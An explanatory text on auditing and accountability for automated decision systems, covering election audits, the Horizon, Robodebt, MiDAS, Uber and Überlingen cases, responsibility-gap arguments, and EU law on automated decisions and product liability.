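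Some systems replace the paper with mathematical proofs. A voter can use these to confirm that the total includes her vote, without being able to prove to a vote buyer how she voted. Such systems can be software-independent too, but most voters would have to trust experts on the mathematics.

### How many ballots to check

Paper ballots provide a check on the scanner only if somebody looks at them. Counting them all by hand would lose the scanner's speed, so auditors can examine a random sample instead. This works best if the scanner prints a number on each ballot after the voter has let go of it, so that auditors can compare each sampled ballot with the scanner's record of it.

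Suppose the scanner counts 100,000 ballots in a two-candidate race and reports 55,000 votes for Byrne and 45,000 for Nolan, a lead of 10,000. Each Nolan ballot misread as a vote for Byrne adds two to the lead, because it takes one vote from Nolan and gives one to Byrne. If Byrne did not actually win, the scanner must therefore have misread at least 5,000 ballots, or 5% of the total. It would take even more errors of another kind, such as reading blank ballots as votes for Byrne.

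The auditors draw n ballots at random and compare each with its record. If Byrne did not really win, the chance that any one comparison finds no error is at most 0.95, and the chance that all n find none is at most 0.95ⁿ. To bring that below 5%, they need

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

So 59 ballots are enough. The 3/n rule for a model that makes no errors in testing is the same calculation, and would give 60. A closer result requires a larger sample.

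| Reported result | Ballots that must be wrong | Sample if no errors appear |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 45% | 5% | 59 |
| 52% to 48% | 2% | 149 |
| 50.5% to 49.5% | 0.5% | 598 |

The size of the electorate hardly matters. With ten million ballots instead of 100,000, the same percentages would need samples of the same size. If the auditors find errors, they draw more ballots, and if doubt remains, they count everything by hand. Statisticians call this a risk-limiting audit because it limits the chance that a wrong outcome survives, here to 5%. Colorado has run such audits statewide since 2017.

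If the auditors can't match papers to records, they can count how many papers in a sample are for each candidate. This requires a much larger sample, about 600 papers on average for a 55% to 45% result. Either way, officials must have kept the papers safe and must choose the sample in public after the scanner's records are fixed. Otherwise, a cheat could make sure that the chosen ballots showed nothing wrong.

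Irish elections would be harder to audit than this example. A candidate may win comfortably because another candidate was eliminated by three votes at the fourth count, so auditors would have to check every elimination that could have changed the winners. The simplest safeguard for such a contest may be a full hand count, which Ireland still uses.

### The German ruling

Around two million Germans voted on Nedap machines in the federal election of 2005. Two voters, the physicist Ulrich Wiesner and his father Joachim, challenged the machines' use, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in their favour in March 2009.

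The Court based its decision on the principle that elections are public. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of the vote and the count reliably and without special technical knowledge. With the Nedap machines, a voter could see only that the machine had accepted a vote, and election officials could see only the totals it displayed. The Court did not accept that official testing and approval could make up for this, because the public would still have to take the experts' word.

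The Court let the 2005 result stand because there was no evidence that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had tampered with them. In the Irish Commission's terms, it found the machines unconstitutional for lack of demonstrable accuracy, and their fundamental accuracy was not in question. The Court also left room for electronic voting if people could check the result some other way, for instance against a paper record.

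Its standard is stricter than software independence in one respect, because it requires that ordinary citizens be able to do the checking. Proofs that only a cryptographer can follow would have difficulty meeting it. An audit of paper ballots comes closer, because anyone can watch an official draw a ballot and read out the name on it, even if not everyone can work out why 59 is the right number.

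### What carries over to deep learning

A neural network can also be accurate without anyone being able to confirm it. A hospital can check its network by keeping the original scans and following up patients whom the network cleared, roughly as paper ballots allow a vote count to be checked. If it keeps only the network's scores, a missed cancer may leave no trace, like a wrongly recorded electronic vote. British sub-postmasters faced this difficulty in the Horizon case, because the software they disputed also produced the accounts that the Post Office used against them.

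The Commission's worry about new versions is more serious for neural networks. Its experts could have checked a changed counting program against their own second program. A hospital whose supplier retrains a network has no such program to check it against. It could compare the network with another company's, but a disagreement would not show which was wrong, and both might make the same mistakes.

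The tie-breaking fault has no close counterpart in deep learning either, because engineers may never find out why a network missed a tumour. Once the experts had found the voting program's fault, they could say exactly which rule it had broken and when it would happen again.

Random checks also work for deep learning, but they need much larger samples. An election has a single outcome, and errors that don't change the winner do little harm. With a 10-point lead, the scanner could misread 4% of ballots and Byrne would still have won. A hospital can't dismiss errors this way, because each one affects a different patient. If it checked 59 of a network's decisions and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 5%, or 5,000 wrong decisions in 100,000.

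Human checkers are also less reliable for scans than for ballots, because radiologists may disagree about a shadow, while people nearly always agree about whom a paper ballot is for. A single radiologist auditing a network would therefore approve some of its misses, so a proper audit has to wait for biopsies or later scans.

In one way, decisions about individuals are easier to check than votes. Because ballots are secret, a voter cannot ask officials to show her that the machine recorded her vote correctly. A claimant who loses a benefit knows the system's decision and her own income. If the office tells her which figures it used, she can find a mistake that a random sample would probably miss.

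## Case reports of misplaced trust

Ireland dropped its voting machines before anyone could show that they had changed a result. In other cases, public bodies and companies kept relying on a computer system while its errors harmed people, sometimes for years. Inquiries, courts and accident investigators have reconstructed several of these cases in enough detail to show who could have noticed the error and why it lasted. Most of the software in these cases followed written rules.

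### Horizon and the Post Office

In 1999 the British Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who run most branches as self-employed contractors, entered each transaction at a terminal, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster, and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting.

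Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. One fault, found at a branch in Falkirk, could make a cash transfer between two terminals register twice at the receiving end. After a transfer of £2,000, Horizon's records would then include £2,000 that the branch had never had.

Sub-postmasters noticed Horizon's errors first, because they knew what had gone into the safe. But they could see only their own branch's figures, while Fujitsu held the records of known faults. The Post Office's helpline told many callers that nobody else had the problem. Horizon gave them no way to mark a figure as disputed, and they had to declare that the cash matched the accounts before the branch could keep trading. Some signed for money they did not have, hoping the error would correct itself, and the Post Office prosecuted them for the false declaration.

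Fujitsu and the Post Office were much better placed to connect the complaints. Fujitsu's engineers knew of bugs, and its staff could change a branch's accounts remotely, and the Post Office denied for years that they could. But the Post Office was investigating and prosecuting crimes in which it was the supposed victim. Admitting that Horizon could show a false shortfall would have cast doubt on every conviction the Post Office had won.

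Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison or lost everything they owned, and some took their own lives. The software errors became public after Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, and people who had each believed they were alone began to find one another. More than 500 of them sued the Post Office together. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that in December 2019, 20 years after the first installations, Mr Justice Fraser concluded in their case that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls.

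The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026), the justice ministry had assessed 1,002 cases by October 2025 and identified 611 people whose convictions the statute had quashed. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants by the end of September 2026.

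The Post Office is still contesting some convictions linked to Capture, an accounting program that branches used between 1992 and 2000, before Horizon. Flinders, in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, quotes both sides. Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chairman, argues that it is unclear how far these prosecutions relied on Capture, and that other evidence may support the convictions. Christopher Hodges, who chairs the board that advises on compensation, answers that an independent commission has already investigated and found the convictions unsafe. He also thinks the Post Office has a blatant conflict of interest. The Court of Appeal has to decide how much weight a jury gave to the program some 30 years ago.

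### The presumption that computers work

A change in the rules of evidence made the Horizon prosecutions easier. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Mason explains in *Evidence from computers* that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, decided in 1997 that this requirement served "no useful purpose". Parliament repealed it, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence to the contrary.

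The Law Commission did not expect this to be too heavy a burden for defendants. But a sub-postmaster could rebut the presumption only by pointing to a fault, and other people held the evidence of faults. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly sought more of Horizon's records before her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Jo Hamilton, another sub-postmaster whose conviction the courts later overturned, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working.

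The UK government has accepted part of this criticism. It asked for evidence on the rule in January 2025, and acknowledged in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that Horizon had exposed the presumption's limits. However, DIGIT reports that the government attributes the sub-postmasters' convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. A new presumption would not stop a prosecutor willing to mislead the court.

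That objection is partly right. Under the old rule, a prosecutor could usually rely on a signed certificate that the computer had worked, and someone at Fujitsu might well have signed one. A rule that made prosecutors hand over the log of known faults would have helped Misra much more. In February 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that came closer to such a rule. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that it would have required prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration, open to challenge by the defence, that their hardware and software were reliable.

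Opponents have argued that such changes would cause long trial delays because computer evidence is now so common. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, Kidron replies that evidence this common can't be allowed to "remain above the law". A court could limit the delays by asking for proof only when a case depends on the software's calculations, as the Horizon cases did, and not for every text message. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes a minister, Lord Stockwood, as saying that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", though the presumption was still in force at the time.

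The presumption that a computer was working correctly would be even less informative for a neural network, which can work correctly and still give a wrong answer. A court would need to know how often the network is wrong in cases like the defendant's.

### Debts from averaged incomes

The Australian government launched Robodebt in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. A claimant's entitlement depended on her earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually covered a whole year. The software divided the year's earnings evenly among 26 fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported.

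Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her earnings for the year were A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was unemployed. To clear herself, she would have to find payslips that could be several years old.

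Anyone who tried this calculation would have seen that averaging gives wrong results for people whose income changes, which includes most people who move on and off benefits. Officials had previously investigated mismatches, often by asking the employer for pay records, but under Robodebt, claimants had to do that work themselves.

The government's own lawyers had also warned in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might be unlawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that they were unlawful. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the method stayed in use. The government gave up averaging in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. A royal commission later traced how officials had kept the scheme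 going. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report on Australia's use of automated decisions, says that the false debts affected hundreds of thousands of people.

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it introduced in October 2013. MiDAS also spread earnings evenly over time, and it compared claimants' statements with employers' records. When the two differed, it sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If they did not answer within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum. Many people learned of the accusation only when the agency took money from their wages or tax refunds, often after the deadline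 for an appeal had passed.

Staff might have noticed how many fraud findings were based only on a claimant's failure to respond, but the agency had cut its workforce when it brought in the software. Claimants' lawyers did notice, because they saw the same questionnaires in case after case. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015, after some of those lawyers had gone to federal court. It later reviewed roughly 40,000 automated findings and concluded that about 85% were wrong.

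### The Uber test car

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software combined their data, classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path. Developers generally use deep learning for this kind of classification.

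| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
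| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions. A single position can't show that someone is walking across the road, so after each change she appeared to be standing still again. The software's design also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

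The car was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, travelling at 45 miles an hour. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, building up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car at that speed can stop in about 42 metres. If the software had kept track of Herzberg's movement, the car would have had room to stop.

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so it had the software wait one second and recheck the hazard before braking. The software gave the operator no warning during that second. By then, the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash. The software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles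 an hour.

Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact.

Uber relied on the operator behind the wheel to catch what the software missed. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her. But the NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", and blamed Uber for doing too little to prevent it and for supervising its operators poorly.

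Uber could have foreseen this. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, which must have made the work monotonous, and a camera recorded where operators looked. Streetsblog USA, citing Bloomberg, reports that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one five months earlier. Nobody outside the company was checking either. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Arizona's authorities told investigators they had collected no safety information from companies testing such cars. The cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents, but these gave little warning because in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car.

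Misclassifying a woman with a bicycle is the kind of error that engineers should expect from a learned system. It became fatal because people had written rules that discarded the record of her movements and delayed the brakes, and had switched off Volvo's system, the car's other protection. After the crash, Uber made three changes that did not require a better classifier. It left Volvo's system on, and it changed its own software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to brake hard even when the car could not avoid a collision.

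### The collision over Überlingen

People can also do harm by rejecting a machine that is right. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had TCAS, a collision warning system whose software follows written rules. When two aircraft are on course to collide, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The table is based on *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

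| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins an order to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS says climb, but crew begin to descend | TCAS says descend, and crew obey |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS says descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew report their descent to the controller |
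| 21:35:24 | TCAS says climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on that flight, noticed the conflict and pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them to look for the other aircraft on their right, when it was on their left.

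The controller was in a poor position to help. He was working alone because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice the Swiss air traffic service had tolerated for years. He noticed the danger too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. TCAS did not send him the advice it gave the crews, so he could not have known that the Boeing was descending until its crew reported it, 23 seconds after the advice and 13 seconds before the collision.

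The Tupolev's crew were not reckless. The BFU found that the international rules, the manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' procedures were incomplete and partly contradictory. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* notes that the pilots' guide described TCAS as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority. It also quotes the BFU's conclusion that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS.

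At Überlingen, TCAS was tracking both aircraft and had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew instructed to climb had good reason to trust TCAS more than the controller, but they obeyed the controller, and both aircraft descended. Coordinated instructions work only if everyone follows them. A radiologist who rejects a network's advice doesn't create the same danger, because the network isn't directing another doctor to do the opposite. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS instructions precedence over a controller's.

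That ambiguity had nearly caused two Japan Airlines aircraft to collide in 2001. Japan's investigators asked for the same rule change, but they published their report 11 days after the Überlingen collision.

### Disputes in 2026

Several current disputes resemble the older cases, although nobody has investigated them as thoroughly yet. In December 2021, the US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool it uses on some disability claims. The tool gathers a veteran's medical records, summarizes them and determines whether the claim is ready for a human rater or needs another medical examination first. An investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, carried by KSL, found that errors in collecting evidence rose from about 66,000 in the 2021 fiscal year to more than 329,000 in 2026.

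The department says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. It says appeals to higher-level reviewers quadrupled between 2020 and 2026, so the reviewers found more mistakes. One of its officials told Congress that accuracy in a sample of claims was close to 94%, the highest in two years. Critics, including a lawyer who specializes in veterans' appeals, blame the tool for at least part of the rise. Staff at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often misses details.

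A fourfold rise in appeals could account for most of a fivefold rise in errors. It does not explain why the share of decisions that reviewers sent back rose from 23% in 2021 to 35% in 2026. But the tool may not have caused that increase either. A 2022 law opened benefits to many veterans exposed to toxic substances, for example, and their claims may be harder to document. The published figures do not separate the tool's errors from people's. In one 2025 case, the appeals board found significant discrepancies between an automated summary and a veteran's records, so the tool does make mistakes, but one case is not enough to estimate how often. The department extended the tool gradually to more offices and medical conditions, so it could compare the error rate for the same condition before and after each step.

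The Australian government uses the Integrated Assessment Tool to determine how much help older people receive at home. The Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, warned that Australia risked repeating Robodebt. Tin Tức reports that critics say the tool often underestimates people's needs, and that assessors may not correct a result they think is wrong. Its report includes no reply from the government to these claims. The restriction may be justified, because many people make results worse when they override an accurate system, and a fixed rule treats similar applicants alike. But this argument depends on the tool being accurate, and by forbidding corrections the government also loses a record of disagreements that could show whether the tool is accurate. A bill introduced by Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, would require agencies to tell people when a system has made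 a decision, explain the grounds and offer a review.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model that selects benefit claims for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says its staff will make every decision on the selected cases. It also says that such reviews have already saved £1.7 billion, and that it has to keep some of the model's criteria secret to protect the benefit system. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, replies that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside Britain. The group also found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, which means that many people go through an intrusive check that finds no error.

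The 21% figure could support either side. If the model identifies incorrect claims better than the present method, fewer people with correct claims will face a review. But the department will learn whether a claim is correct only if it reviews it, which is the selective labels problem again. If the model mostly flags disabled claimants, the department will find more errors among them simply because it reviews more of their claims. To test the model fairly, the department would also have to review a random sample of claims and compare how often each method finds an error in each group.

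### Why the errors lasted

Under Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS, accused people had to prove that the computer was wrong, so missing evidence counted against them. A sub-postmaster without access to Fujitsu's logs seemed guilty of theft, and an unemployed worker in Michigan who never saw a questionnaire seemed guilty of fraud. Putting the burden of proof on the accused also hid errors from the organisations, because people who could not disprove a debt often paid it, which made the debt look correct.

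Handling complaints one by one hid the errors further. Suppose that ten of 10,000 sub-postmasters steal from their branches in an ordinary year, and that 60 branches report missing money in the year after new software arrives. An investigator who sees one of these cases finds a shortfall and a person with access to the safe, so theft seems likely. Someone who looks at all 60 will ask why theft would suddenly have increased sixfold. If theft is as common as before, about 50 of the 60 sub-postmasters are innocent, so the odds are five to one that any particular one of them is innocent. Unlike any sub-postmaster, the Post Office could have done this calculation with its own files.

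Sub-postmasters also had no record independent of Horizon to appeal to. Robodebt's victims who had kept their payslips did have such a record, and could often clear themselves. After the air and road accidents, flight recorders and the car's stored data let investigators with no stake in the result work out what had happened almost to the second, and both investigations were complete within two years. But each accident left a wreck or a body to investigate, which a false debt does not.

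### Rates that inquiries cannot supply

An inquiry starts with a known failure, so its findings can't be used to estimate how often such systems fail. That would require counting the systems that worked as well, and few governments hold public inquiries into those. Even a single case seldom gives a useful error rate. More than 14,000 people have received compensation over Horizon, but that figure isn't enough to calculate what share of its accounts were wrong.

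These cases also don't show whether people would have done better. Michigan's review comes closest to a comparison, finding that about 44% of the fraud findings involving staff were wrong, compared with 85% of the automated ones. But staff may have handled different kinds of cases, and may often have seen the same software's output. The review also covered only fraud findings, so it left out honest claims that the system paid and frauds that it missed.

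Collections of famous failures may also make software look worse than people. When a program makes the same mistake 40,000 times, the victims can eventually find one another, and a court can condemn the method. A court has no single method to condemn if 400 officials each make 100 different mistakes, and most of the victims may never learn that others had the same experience. For a fair comparison, a benefits agency could have officers decide a random sample of claims without the software, then have independent reviewers check both those decisions and the automated ones.

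## Who answers for an automated decision

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain a decision, to bear the blame or the cost if it was wrong, and to put things right. Different parties may do each of these. In the Horizon case, a judge worked out what the software could have done, Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions and the government paid the compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to say who was responsible. Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame for what a system that learns does.

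### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument's usual starting point is a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, about machines that learn, including neural networks. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had some control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers of a learned system do not write its behaviour and cannot predict what it will do in a new case.
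3. The people who use it cannot predict this either.
4. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
5. When it causes harm, there may therefore be nobody to blame.

Matthias thought society could avoid the gap only by giving up such machines, which he considered unrealistic. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He thought blaming programmers for what such a weapon did would be like blaming parents for the acts of their adult children. The commander who sent it did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow believed that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concluded armies should not use these weapons.

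The second and third steps are weaker than they look, because people can often predict how many errors a system will make without knowing which cases it will get wrong. In the NHS test, Lunit's network missed 36 of 318 cancers at the threshold its developer chose. A hospital using it would have known that it would miss some cancers, but not which patients would be affected. Negligence generally depends on whether a careful person would have foreseen that kind of harm, so makers and hospitals can be to blame for testing too few cases, choosing a bad threshold or using a network on a scanner that nobody has checked.

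Some harms remain for which nobody is at fault. Suppose a hospital tests a network carefully and finds that it catches more cancers than its radiologists do. The network then misses a tumour that a radiologist would have seen. The patient is harmed, but nobody acted badly. Medicine already has many such harms, since careful doctors also miss tumours. Learned systems add to them, particularly when a network has learned a shortcut that no reasonable test would have revealed.

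### Replies to the argument

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap is four separate gaps. The culpability gap, which Matthias described, is the lack of anyone who deserves blame. A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot understand or explain their own part in a decision, and a public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. An active responsibility gap exists when people do not know they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

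These gaps need different remedies. A law that makes a company pay compensation does not help a benefits officer explain a score, and training the officer does not help a claimant whose letters nobody answers. Robodebt had little or no culpability gap, because officials had received legal warnings and could check the arithmetic, but claimants still could not get a proper explanation of their debts. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole arrangement, including the people in it, so that it responds to human reasons and at least one person involved understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

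Daniel Tigard, also writing in 2021, denies that there is a gap. He points out that holding someone responsible can mean demanding an answer or trying to change future behaviour, as well as blaming them. A hospital can owe a patient an explanation and a correction even if nobody there was careless. That seems right, but it leaves open Matthias's narrower claim that sometimes nobody deserves blame. Tigard's reply does show that a victim may still get most of what she needs.

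John Danaher argued in 2022 that some gaps in responsibility are welcome. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it, the doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, and the family of the patient who dies may blame her. Handing the choice to a machine could spare her that burden. This is a benefit, but somebody still has to decide which factors the machine should use, such as age or the chance of survival. The family could reasonably ask that person to defend the policy, even if they should not blame anyone for the death.

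### Blame on the nearest operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found that when automated systems fail, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers.

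One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel made the valve appear closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Accounts of the accident stressed their errors, although the panel had misled them. Elish drew on a few famous accidents, so her work cannot show how common the pattern is.

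The outcome of the Uber crash in Arizona fits it fairly well. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced a charge of negligent homicide and in July 2023 pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. A judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

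Vasquez had some control, since she could have watched the road and braked. But she did not design the software to wait a second before reacting, switch off Volvo's braking system, or cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The criminal case dealt only with her share of the responsibility.

A Florida jury divided responsibility differently. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in April 2019 George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for his phone. The car had Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend.

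In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a law firm's analysis written from the defence side, calls the verdict the first in America to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

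Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he was not watching the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs said that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 promotional film, mentioned by the judge before the trial, in which Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. This advertising weakens Tesla's argument that McGee alone was to blame.

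The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending in August. The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would expand the law by requiring car makers to adopt features not standard in the industry. Punitive damages are more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, so even a partial victory could greatly reduce that amount.

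The nearest operator took most of the blame in Florida too, but not all of it. One reason for the difference may be that a civil trial can examine a company's choices in detail. According to Electrek, an electric-car news site, the verdict matters because jurors saw Tesla's internal evidence. Electrek also reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of such driving systems died in committee in March 2026. Two cases under different laws are a weak test of Elish's finding, but the Tesla verdict shows that the pattern is not inevitable.

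### What European law gives the person affected

By December 2026, the European Union had three main laws on these questions. They give people different things and start at different times.

| Rule | What it provides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection regulation, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions, and human review | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of some decisions made with AI | From August 2026, though with a complication |
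| AI Act, high-risk duties | Human oversight, testing and records | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injury and some other damage | To products first sold or used after 8 December 2026 |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

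In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve each result. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender might owe her an explanation it could not give, while the agency, which knew how it had calculated the score, would not owe her one.

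The ruling does not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score, and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions would not prove reliance. The judge in Dane County usually matched the risk score's recommendation even without seeing it. Ideally, someone would test a lender's reliance by comparing its decisions with and without the score.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn, in an understandable form, which personal data the check had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it has to show it to a court or regulator,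 which decides how much the customer may see.

### Delayed duties under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one respect, because it applies even if a person made the final decision using a system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the article covers only one official list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, credit and public benefits. AI in medical devices generally falls under a different list, so if a network misread a woman's mammogram, she would usually have no claim under Article 86.

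The EU postponed most high-risk duties in 2026, but according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments changed only the starting dates they specifically addressed. Article 86 therefore seems to have applied since 2 August. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows that the postponed sections include the one that classifies systems as high-risk. An employer could argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027. A rejected applicant could answer that the EU would have postponed Article 86 too if it had wanted to. A court may have to settle this.

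Enforcement is also uneven. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says that most member states were not on track to set up their supervisory authorities by the August deadline. It explains that the delay to the high-risk duties is meant to give time for technical standards, which will set out how makers can comply.

Once the AI Act's duties apply, makers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and help those people stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise this emphasis on makers and awareness, because much of the bias comes from the setting in which people work, such as how many cases they have to review, which the maker does not control. Their objection fits the evidence that doctors trained to evaluate a language model critically still followed errors planted in its output. Laux and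 Ruschemeier want the technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI, and want both makers and users to be held accountable.

### Paying for damage without proof of fault

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to show that anyone was careless. The directive counts software as a product, and its preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For compensation, at least, this means a manufacturer can be responsible for harm that nobody could predict.

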